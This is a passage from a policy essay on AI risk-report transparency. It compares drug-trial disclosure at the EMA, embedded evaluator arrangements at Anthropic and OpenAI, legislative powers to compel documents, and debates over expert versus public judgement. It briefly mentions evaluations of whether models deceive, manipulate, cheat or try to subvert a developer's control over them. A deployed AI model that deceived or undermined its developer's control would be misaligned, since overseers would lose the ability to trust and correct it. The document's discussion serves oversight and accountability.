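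The federal government has taken the companies' side in at least one case. In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a separate AI law, arguing in part that it compelled speech, and the US Justice Department moved to join the challenge, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, counts the case as the first win for the department's AI Litigation Task Force. The foundation also describes a presidential order directing the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. By June the commission was still waiting for an evaluation from the Commerce Department.

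### How drug regulators came to publish trial reports

Drug companies once made much the same claims about clinical trials. They ran the trials on their own products, gave detailed reports to regulators and chose which results to publish in journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) results for 12 antidepressants with those in the journals. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36, only three were published as negative, 11 were published in a form that suggested success, and 22 were never published. In the journals, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, whereas the FDA had judged 51% of all 74 trials positive.

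Governments also made expensive decisions on incomplete evidence. Britain spent £424 million on a stockpile of the influenza drug Tamiflu, partly in the hope that it would prevent serious complications. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that a key analysis behind this hope relied on ten trials, eight of which had never been fully published. Researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, spent more than three years trying to get the full trial reports from the manufacturer, Roche. Their 2014 review found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, but found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

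The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, initially sided with the companies on secrecy. In 2007 two researchers in Copenhagen, Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen, asked it for trial reports on two slimming drugs. The agency refused, to protect the makers' commercial interests. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, whose staff inspected the documents and found nothing commercially confidential in them. The agency relented in 2010 and began releasing reports on request.

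In October 2014 the EMA adopted a policy of publishing clinical reports without waiting for a request. It publishes them once it has finished with an application, whether the application was approved, refused or withdrawn. The company proposes redactions and justifies each one, but the agency decides which to accept. Readers must agree not to use the reports to seek approval for a competing drug. The first reports appeared in October 2016. In its review of the first year, the agency said it had accepted commercial redactions on about 0.01% of 1.3 million pages.

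Companies fought the change in court. PTC Therapeutics had a conditional EU approval for Translarna, a drug for a fatal muscle-wasting disease. When someone requested the trial report in 2015, the EMA decided to release it without details such as batch numbers and the method of measuring the drug's concentration. PTC argued that the whole report was confidential and that a rival could use it to prepare its own application. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice recommended that the court rule for PTC.

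In January 2020 the court ruled for the EMA, holding that it did not have to presume that a trial report was confidential. A company that objects must identify the passages and explain specifically how their release would harm it, and the risk must be foreseeable, not merely hypothetical. Judge Bernal made a similar complaint about xAI's abstract claims, although the two cases involved different laws.

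The EMA won in court, but it had suspended its publication programme in 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam after the Brexit vote. It made an exception for Covid-19 medicines, but did not resume publication for other new drugs until September 2023. Canada began a similar programme in 2019. The FDA started a voluntary pilot in 2018 and ended it two years later, after only one company had taken part. As for Translarna, the EU declined to renew its approval in 2025 because further studies had not confirmed that it worked.

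### What carries over to AI

The comparison with drug regulation holds best for the claim that a whole document is secret. Drug makers made this claim about trial reports, but officials who reviewed the reports line by line found very few passages that qualified as confidential. The European Medicines Agency could publish safety and efficacy results while keeping manufacturing details confidential, and an AI regulator could likewise separate test results from training methods. In both industries, the company that runs the tests also profits from a good result, so outsiders have reason to want the full record.

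The biggest difference is that drug companies can't sell a medicine until a regulator has seen the evidence, so the EMA already had the reports and the dispute was only about sharing them. Officials in Brussels have the equivalent AI documents, but officials in California don't. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, but a journalist who requested a report could cite the PTC ruling and ask that the company justify each deletion.

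Drug companies have other protection after publication. Patents cover many of their products, and for years after an approval, EU law stops makers of generic copies from relying on the original company's trial data. AI developers depend more on secrecy, because training techniques are hard to patent and copying by rivals is hard to prove. That is a good reason to protect training details more strictly than a drug regulator would, but it gives little reason to withhold scores or sample sizes.

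Delays in publication also matter more for AI than for medicines. A medicine may stay on the market for decades, so a trial report published a year after approval is still useful to doctors and patients. An AI model may be obsolete within a year of its release. If developers could dispute each passage in court before publication, as PTC did for more than four years, the evidence would appear long after anyone could act on it. A rule for AI would need a reviewer who can settle disputes within weeks, and would have to make developers publish the undisputed parts in the meantime.

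## Confidential access for evaluators and legislators

Under any plausible law, the public will never see some parts of a risk report, because those parts would help an attacker or a rival. A developer could still show them to a trusted outsider, who would tell the public what they mean. Financial audits already work this way, with an auditor examining a company's records and shareholders reading the auditor's short opinion. For AI, the outsider could be a private evaluator, a government tester or a committee of legislators.

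Confidential access protects secrets as long as the evaluators and legislators keep them. But the public then has to rely on their skill and on how freely they can speak.

### The case for auditors who see everything

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication alone can't give people good reason to trust frontier developers. Many important details are legitimately secret, and interpreting them takes expertise. Companies in other industries also have a poor record of "checking their own homework". The paper therefore proposes that independent auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditors would examine the whole company, including the models it never releases, its protection against theft and how it makes decisions about safety.

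Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for every frontier developer. Level 2 requires more access and less reliance on the company's own statements, and they want the leading companies to reach it soon. Only a level 4 audit could rule out serious deception by the company, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

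A developer could show its most sensitive material on its own premises to a few members of the audit team, who would sign a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that no outsider may see, though the auditor would have to trust the AI. Because developers change their systems constantly, auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse once those assumptions no longer held.

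At the end of the audit, the board and executives would get the full report, and in some cases a regulator would too. The public could get a summary or a redacted version. Readers would have to rely more on the auditor's conclusion than under Cotra's evidence transparency, so the choice of auditor would matter more. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which evaluate frontier models and could gain from a larger market for audits.

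### Rules for embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Charnock and colleagues compare these evaluators to the inspectors who work permanently inside other risky businesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot prepare meat for people to eat unless a federal inspector is present.

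Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. If an evaluator asked for further access, the company would have to provide it or explain why not. Evaluators would test systems, question staff and read internal records, then compare their findings from each. In the invented biology trial, an evaluator who could read the session logs or talk informally with the testing team would probably find the software fault.

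Access is useful to the public only if the evaluator can report what it finds. Charnock and colleagues recommend the most detailed of their four levels of publication. The developer would see each report first and have a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer couldn't cut a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also tell readers whether any cuts affected the conclusions. Under these rules, the developer in the biology trial could remove the test questions from the report, but not the description of the software fault.

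The paper also covers what happens when a company ignores a serious finding. A senior employee would be formally responsible for responding, and the company would publish a plan stating which recommendations it accepts. Unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body and, as the practice matures, to a government body as a last resort. Without the government body, an evaluator who found something alarming could appeal only to people who work for the company or oversee it.

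Companies have reasons to hesitate beyond the loss of secrets. A court may be able to order the disclosure of board minutes or incident reports once a company has shared them with an outsider. Staff may also censor themselves in front of evaluators or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. And evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may adopt its views, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' coworkers outside the company review their findings.

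### METR inside Anthropic

The best test of confidential access so far is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

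METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called that guess substantially uncertain.

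Someone who saw only these figures could reasonably settle on 1.4 or reach no estimate at all. METR's staff had seen much more, but the agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR reports that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the main conclusions.

METR secured the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. It did so at the top of the report and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If METR had lacked this right, readers would have mistaken the published evidence for the whole case.

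Readers can't tell from the warning which way the missing evidence points. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That is plausible, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Other scientists might interpret it differently if they could see it. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further. A government deciding how urgently to act would want that analysis more than almost anything else in the report.

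### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, writes that Byrne gave the company a week to provide it or explain each redaction.

Anthropic refused on December 4. White (2026), its head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave this reason for the redactions as a whole and did not address them individually. White accepted that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

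Byrne (2026) replied the same day that companies may have a case for not publishing secret commercial information, but "that does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". He asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. No reply was public by December 5.

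Byrne's second letter exposes a gap in Anthropic's argument. Both of White's reasons are about rivals learning the information, but rivals would not learn it from a committee that kept it secret. Anthropic had already accepted that some outsiders could see the evidence when it gave METR access. White also mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI safety laws to include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Legislators can hardly set such a limit sensibly without seeing the best evidence of the current speed.

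Anthropic has a better argument, which White did not make. METR signed an agreement that defined what it could publish, has a detailed confidentiality policy and trains its staff to follow it. A parliamentary committee has made no such promise, its membership changes, and each extra reader adds to the risk of a leak. The company could compromise with Byrne by letting a few members and a technical adviser read the report in its London office without taking copies. This would not be unusual, since Illinois will let developers impose similar conditions on auditors.

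### OpenAI's agreements and the White House Accord

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, and kept the authority to require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything, since some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators.

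OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access. On November 16, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce are to examine how well OpenAI detects and prevents misbehaviour by its models. The fourth, Goodfire, analyses the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

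The evaluators' own accounts support that judgement. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests of whether models deceive, manipulate or cheat. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. However, Transluce can publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

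OpenAI will let Transluce study at least one model that it uses only internally, but Transluce may not publish any results about such models. This restriction is especially important because these are the models the public already knows least about. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than management will read them. But if the committee thinks management is wrong to proceed, the public may never find out about the disagreement.

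Apollo Research has a longer pilot, with six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). The pilot will investigate whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them or their successors. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

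The terms also let Apollo publish something it learned from an employee in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an evaluator worked under this rule in the biology trial, and a tester mentioned over lunch that a fault had cut three sessions short. If the logs showed the fault, the evaluator could report it. If the logs no longer existed and OpenAI declined to confirm the remark, the evaluator could tell readers only that the company had declined. Evaluators go inside a company to learn facts that exist only in people's memories. The rule protects the company from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company control over whether those facts are published.

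By December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this could prevent a definite answer (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to run it and the evaluators are credible, but he thinks it falls short of what Altman promised.

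OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic also signed. Anthropic says companies pledged in the Accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A pledge worded that way is very easy to keep, because it could cover anything from six weeks with a handful of models to a team with a desk, a laptop and free access to the company's records. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's announcement cited the Accord but not Altman's stronger promise, and he worries that the company is retreating from that promise.

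The table compares four arrangements, including METR's earlier pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator could see | What the company can keep out of print | What the evaluator can tell readers about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, early 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models and non-public answers to questions | Any non-public information about itself | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
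| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal research data and about fifteen interviews | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | Confidential information, and staff remarks that nobody can confirm | How the limits affected its conclusions, and any refusal to confirm a remark |
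| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Non-public information, and every result about internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

All four companies kept the right to remove non-public information, which is much broader than the right Charnock and colleagues recommend. Evaluators have done better at securing the right to describe an assessment's limits, shown in the last column. This right barely burdens a company and helps readers judge how far to trust a report, so a law could reasonably require it for every outside assessment.

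### What keeps an evaluator independent

Money is the obvious threat to an auditor's independence. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and earned $52 million from it in 2000, more than half of that for work other than auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and people to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

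METR and Transluce avoid part of the problem by refusing payment from the companies they assess. METR can afford to, since its *Updates* page records funding commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026. Free access to models is also valuable, though, and METR uses the access companies give it for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Goodfire's position is more awkward, because an evaluator that might one day accept an acquisition offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which is some evidence of independence.

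Access can influence an evaluator as much as payment, because a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. METR was unusually candid about this in its report on the four companies, writing that its work depends on strong working relationships with developers and that this had affected both the study's design and smaller decisions.

Any company could withdraw before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not tell the public. Readers of the report therefore can't know whether other companies started and then withdrew. METR contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

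The last of these is the least worrying, because any careful evaluator drops claims it can't defend, and METR stands by its conclusions. Avoiding comparisons is probably a greater loss to readers. The Toxics Release Inventory put pressure on factories partly because anyone could rank them, and METR had data on four leading developers that no outsider could otherwise compare. It chose to give up much of that pressure so that all four would join a first study. That may have been worthwhile for a pilot, but avoiding comparisons would be a poor permanent rule.

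A hypothetical calculation shows how much an evaluator's independence affects the confidence readers should place in its endorsement. Suppose a reader thinks a company's safety claim has a 50% chance of being sound. An evaluator with full access endorses 95% of sound claims and 10% of unsound ones. If it endorses this claim, the reader should be about 90% confident that the claim is sound. Now suppose the evaluator wants to be invited back, so it still endorses 95% of sound claims but also endorses half of unsound ones. The reader should then be only about 66% confident. The published endorsement is identical in both cases, so readers need other information to tell the two evaluators apart.

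Readers can judge whether a company has unduly influenced an evaluator partly by the evaluator's record of disagreeing with it. METR's record is fairly good, since it found an argument in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate and thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own threshold by the summer. Published evidence also lets other experts check whether the evaluator's judgement was reasonable. Redacting that evidence therefore does more damage when the evaluator depends on the company, because it removes readers' best way of detecting undue influence.

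A company's formal right to block a report can also influence what it says, even if the company never uses that right, because the writers know it exists. Companies could once require METR to submit certain reports for approval, but in the four-company study they had no right to approve the final text and saw a draft only a week before publication. Anthropic still had a veto over METR's October review of its misalignment risks. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made minor changes after the company's feedback, but none to their conclusions, and that they expect different terms in future.

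Confidential access also restricts what evaluators can contribute to public debate. In its confidentiality policy, as of February 2026, METR told staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. It also warned them that confirming a lack of access to something can reveal a secret by elimination. Companies would not give METR access without such rules, but the rules prevent some of the people who know most about a company from using their non-public knowledge publicly.

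A law requiring companies to admit evaluators would weaken most of these pressures, though a company could still be slow and unhelpful. Having a regulator assign evaluators to companies would remove the incentive to please the client, but the regulator's own competence and politics would matter more.

### Government testers

Governments can also test models themselves, as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do. Both can draw on classified knowledge that METR lacks. Their survival doesn't depend on a developer's money or goodwill, but they usually need its cooperation because they have had access to unreleased models mainly through voluntary agreements.

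Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to the British institute, and that people in Britain feared only the US government would review frontier models in future. Three months later, in the letter to Byrne, White praised the company's work with the same institute. The cooperation is voluntary, so the company can submit some models and withhold others.

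What these bodies publish varies widely. In late 2024 they issued joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that included the methods, the scores and comparisons with earlier models. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models, but it described general trends and mostly did not identify the models. It helps readers judge how fast the technology is changing but hardly helps them judge a particular company. In 2025 the American centre published a detailed and critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The centre needed nobody's permission because the models were free to download.

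Testers can say more about a model that anyone can download than about one they saw under a confidentiality agreement, so that pattern doesn't prove favouritism. But it does mean officials find it easiest to publish criticism of foreign open models and hardest to publish criticism of domestic closed ones. A fixed duty to publish at least a short statement on every model tested would reduce suspicion of favouritism.

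The rules officials work under can also be secret. Semafor reports that the Trump administration declined to publish its AI security framework and prominent organisations on the left and the right wrote to ask for its release. When both the rules and the test results are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company passed a demanding test or an easy one.

Official testers add less independence than you would expect from the number of institutions. METR lists the British institute as a partner and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. It is sensible for governments to use the best experts available, but if the same small group advises companies, governments and the public, its mistakes may go uncorrected in all three.

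### What legislatures can compel

Byrne asked Anthropic for the report, but his committee also had the formal power to demand it. Select committees of the House of Commons can "send for persons, papers and records", though this power is hard to enforce. The Commons last fined anyone in 1666. In 2019 it formally admonished Dominic Cummings, a political strategist, for refusing to give evidence to a committee about campaigning in the Brexit referendum, and within four months he was the prime minister's chief adviser.

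The power works better on someone who is in Britain. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had refused to appear before a Commons committee investigating the company. In November 2018 the committee learned that the founder of a small software company that was suing Facebook in California was visiting London with internal Facebook documents. A House official escorted him to Parliament, and he handed them over. The committee published about 250 pages the following month, although a Californian court had sealed them.

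The unwelcome lesson for AI companies is that a committee that receives a document may decide to publish it, and courts can't easily punish Parliament for doing so. This benefits the public because elected members can overrule a company that exaggerates the danger of disclosure. The committee's power to publish is also the best reason for Anthropic to insist on conditions before it gives Byrne anything.

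The US Congress has stronger powers. A committee can issue a subpoena, and refusing to comply can be a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The Senate can also ask a court to order compliance. Trade secrecy is not an automatic defence. But a member can't issue a subpoena alone, so Casar could only write to Anthropic and complain about the answer. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should read METR's full report and much else, and backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's call to subpoena the company.

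A determined company can still resist a subpoena for a long time. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising site, for documents on how it screened adverts for sex trafficking. Its chief executive refused, so the Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to enforce the subpoena, and a court ordered him to comply that August. The subcommittee's report, published in January 2017, fifteen months after the subpoena, showed that the site had edited adverts to hide signs of crime. No outsider could have proved this without the documents. Some AI models become obsolete in less than fifteen months, so a legislature that wants current evidence needs a standing right to regular reports, with subpoenas in reserve for companies that withhold something.

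### What secret oversight has achieved elsewhere

Since the 1970s, both houses of Congress have had committees that oversee the intelligence agencies. Their members can read classified material and question officials in private. The committees' experience suggests what might happen if a few legislators could read the full versions of AI risk reports.

At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, adding, "not wittingly." Wyden knew from secret briefings that the agency was collecting the phone records of most of the country, but he could not say so. The public learned about it three months later, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents to journalists. Congress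 ended the programme in its existing form in 2015.

A legislator who had read Anthropic's private estimate in August, when the public version put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of two, would have been in a milder version of Wyden's position. Secret evidence can help a legislator ask better questions and supervise someone under existing rules, but it is less useful for changing those rules, because it is hard to build a majority for a new law without telling colleagues and voters why it is necessary.

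The same Senate committee's investigation of the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects is one of the best arguments for confidential access. Committee staff spent years reading more than six million pages of CIA records and concluded that the agency had repeatedly given inaccurate information to Congress, the White House and the public. No one could have shown this from published documents. The committee approved a report of about 6,700 pages in 2012. After long arguments over redactions, it released a summary of roughly 500 pages in December 2014, but the full report is still secret.

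The investigators succeeded because they had the original records, their own staff and several years. A few committee members who spend an afternoon with a company's redacted passages would have none of these, and might simply believe what the company told them. The CIA briefed some of the investigating committee's leaders on its interrogation methods as early as 2002, but those briefings did not reveal what the records later did.

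It also matters who decides what gets published. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee must send its reports to the prime minister before it publishes them. It sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but he did not clear it before the general election that December, and it came out the following July. Anthropic controls the redactions in METR's report in much the same way, except that voters can't remove Anthropic's management. The US Senate gave itself a procedure in 1976 for voting to release classified information over the president's objection. An AI law could give a committee a similar procedure for company documents, after the company has had a chance to explain in private exactly what harm publication would do.

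## The objection that the public cannot judge the results

Even if a company had no secrets to protect, someone could still object that publishing its test results is pointless because few people would understand them. This objection combines three claims:

- Lay people can't understand the tests.
- They will misread the results, and panic or relax when they shouldn't.
- Experts should therefore make the decisions.

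The claims about lay people don't show that experts should decide. If voters are bad at interpreting the results of a biology test on an AI model, they would be wise to take advice, but that doesn't give anyone else the right to decide how much danger they must live with. The argument needs a further premise, such as that whoever understands a risk best may impose it on others. Leaving decisions to experts wouldn't justify secrecy either. Experts at the European Medicines Agency judge whether drugs are good enough to sell, and the agency still publishes the trial reports.

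### The case for experts

The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925) that citizens lack time more than intelligence. They have jobs and families, and they learn about public affairs mostly from short, simplified news reports. He wanted independent experts to gather the facts for officials. The public would do little more than back one side when officials failed to settle a problem.

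Few voters will read a 186-page risk report. In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). But in the same poll, commissioned for a new campaign organisation, voters of both parties agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future.

The philosopher Jason Brennan is more worried about competence. In *Against Democracy* (2016) he compares voters to a jury. A defendant has a fair complaint if the jurors ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint about ignorant voters. His post *Return of the Philosopher King?* on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians lists several alternatives to equal votes, including a body of qualified people who could veto laws but not make them. He admits that nobody has tried the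 most promising versions.

The best evidence that people misread risks comes from psychology. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that strong emotions lead people to give too little weight to how likely a harm is. In one study he describes, people said how much they would pay to avoid taking part in an experiment. When the experiment carried a risk of a $20 penalty, the median offer was $1 if the chance of the penalty was 1% and $18 if it was 99%. When the risk was a painful but harmless electric shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10 for the same increase in probability.

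Sunstein also asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When the risk was ten times as high, the average offer rose by 173% if he described the cancer plainly and by 81% if he described it gruesomely. The difference between those increases was not statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence about emotion, but both increases were far less than tenfold. People can also be reassured too easily. In another study he cites, 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seatbelt after learning that the chance of dying on a single trip was 0.00000025.

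In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein concluded that governments should give more power over risk to experts who are insulated from politics and weigh costs against benefits. His argument is a serious one for AI because a story about an AI-designed plague might cause the same alarm whether the chance of such a plague was one in a thousand or one in a million, and legislators might respond to that alarm.

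However, AI developers seldom state a probability of catastrophe, so readers have no probability to neglect. Sunstein also allows, in a footnote to the 2002 essay, that people may do well to focus on the worst case when they can't assign probabilities at all. In much of the debate about catastrophic AI risk, people can't assign them.

### What death counts leave out

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked three groups of lay people and 15 risk professionals to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while the professionals ranked it 20th. Yet the lay groups expected nuclear power to cause fewer deaths in an average year than anything else on the list.

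The professionals' rankings closely followed annual deaths. Lay people also cared about other features, which Slovic's later studies grouped under two headings. The first, dread, covers a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The second covers whether a hazard is new, hard to observe or slow to take effect. These concerns are reasonable, but acting on them can do harm. Countries that avoided nuclear power often burned more coal, which kills far more people.

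Advanced AI has most of the features that worried Slovic's lay groups. Experts assessing it also lack the statistics that gave Slovic's professionals their advantage, because there are no past deaths to count from a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) criticised *Laws of Fear* for treating the public as an "irrational weigher" of costs and benefits. They proposed treating each person as a "cultural evaluator" who judges dangers partly by what they mean for the kind of society he or she wants. This would explain why people disagree about guns or climate change with each other, rather than the public as a whole disagreeing with experts. If fears express values, leaving decisions to cost-benefit experts excludes those values along with any errors.

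In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that culture influences people's factual beliefs through the same limits on reasoning he had already described. He thought officials should respect people's values but could ignore their mistakes about facts. That distinction is sound but hard to apply to AI risk assessments. Calling a risk "acceptable" in a safety framework combines an estimate of the danger with a judgement about how much danger is worth bearing.

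Dan Kahan, the critique's lead author, thought he could test Sunstein's explanation. If limited reasoning causes these disputes, the people who reason most carefully should disagree least. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), he reports that they disagreed most, on subjects including climate change, fracking and concealed handguns.

Kahan's best-known experiment asked people to interpret a table of data. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of such a task. Among cities with gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. Many people see that 223 is larger than 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of the others, so the data support the opposite conclusion. Kahan found that people who were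 good with numbers used their skill mainly when the correct answer suited their politics.

That finding, which would weaken the case for publication, has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test on five contentious issues with a large, nationally representative sample of Americans. People still did better when the answer suited their politics, but more numerate people did better whether it suited them or not. Numerical skill seems to help people read evidence, so developers have good reason to present their results clearly.

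### Whether knowing more gives a right to decide

The philosopher John Dewey answered Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), writing that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. He also argued that experts who lose touch with the public develop interests of their own. In his view, citizens need to be able to judge what an investigation's findings mean for their common concerns, even if they lack the skill to carry it out. In the invented biology trial, someone who couldn't grade a laboratory plan could still ask why the company set its threshold at 30 points. Dewey's comparison works less well for catastrophes, because people can't wait until they are harmed to judge the risk. They need evidence in advance, and most of it will have to come from experts.

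David Estlund, also a philosopher, calls the step from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in an essay for Cato Unbound, *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). If being right were enough, the truth of Catholicism would give Catholics a right to rule everyone else. Estlund thinks expertise justifies authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise. They might reasonably refuse if they suspected the experts shared a bias nobody had yet thought to check for. An AI developer would have more trouble meeting this standard than an independent agency would, because the developer profits when its own staff judge a model safe.

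The economist Bryan Caplan objected in *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people around too. He argued that if it is arrogant to boss people around because you know better, it is even more arrogant to do it when you don't. Estlund answered in *On Bosses* (2006) that some bosses are legitimate, but they need a better reason than knowing best. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan thinks Estlund's standard is too strict because it would also rule out democracy.

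Brennan agrees with Estlund that expertise alone gives nobody authority, but argues that incompetence should disqualify people from holding power over others. This is the strongest version of the objection because it doesn't require putting experts in charge.

This dispute remains open, but it matters more for voting than for publication. Reading a risk report gives a person no power over anyone else, so even someone who wants fewer people to vote has no reason to stop the public from reading one. Brennan's standard should also apply to the executives who decide whether to release a model, and outsiders can't tell whether those executives are competent without seeing the evidence they used.

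### Experts who disagree

People reasonably defer to structural engineers because engineers mostly agree on their methods and the bridges they approve mostly stay up. AI risk assessment has no comparable record, and its experts sometimes disagree, so people who want to defer to them first have to choose which ones. For example, METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed an early-warning line, and three chemistry experts who assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 gave it very different ratings.

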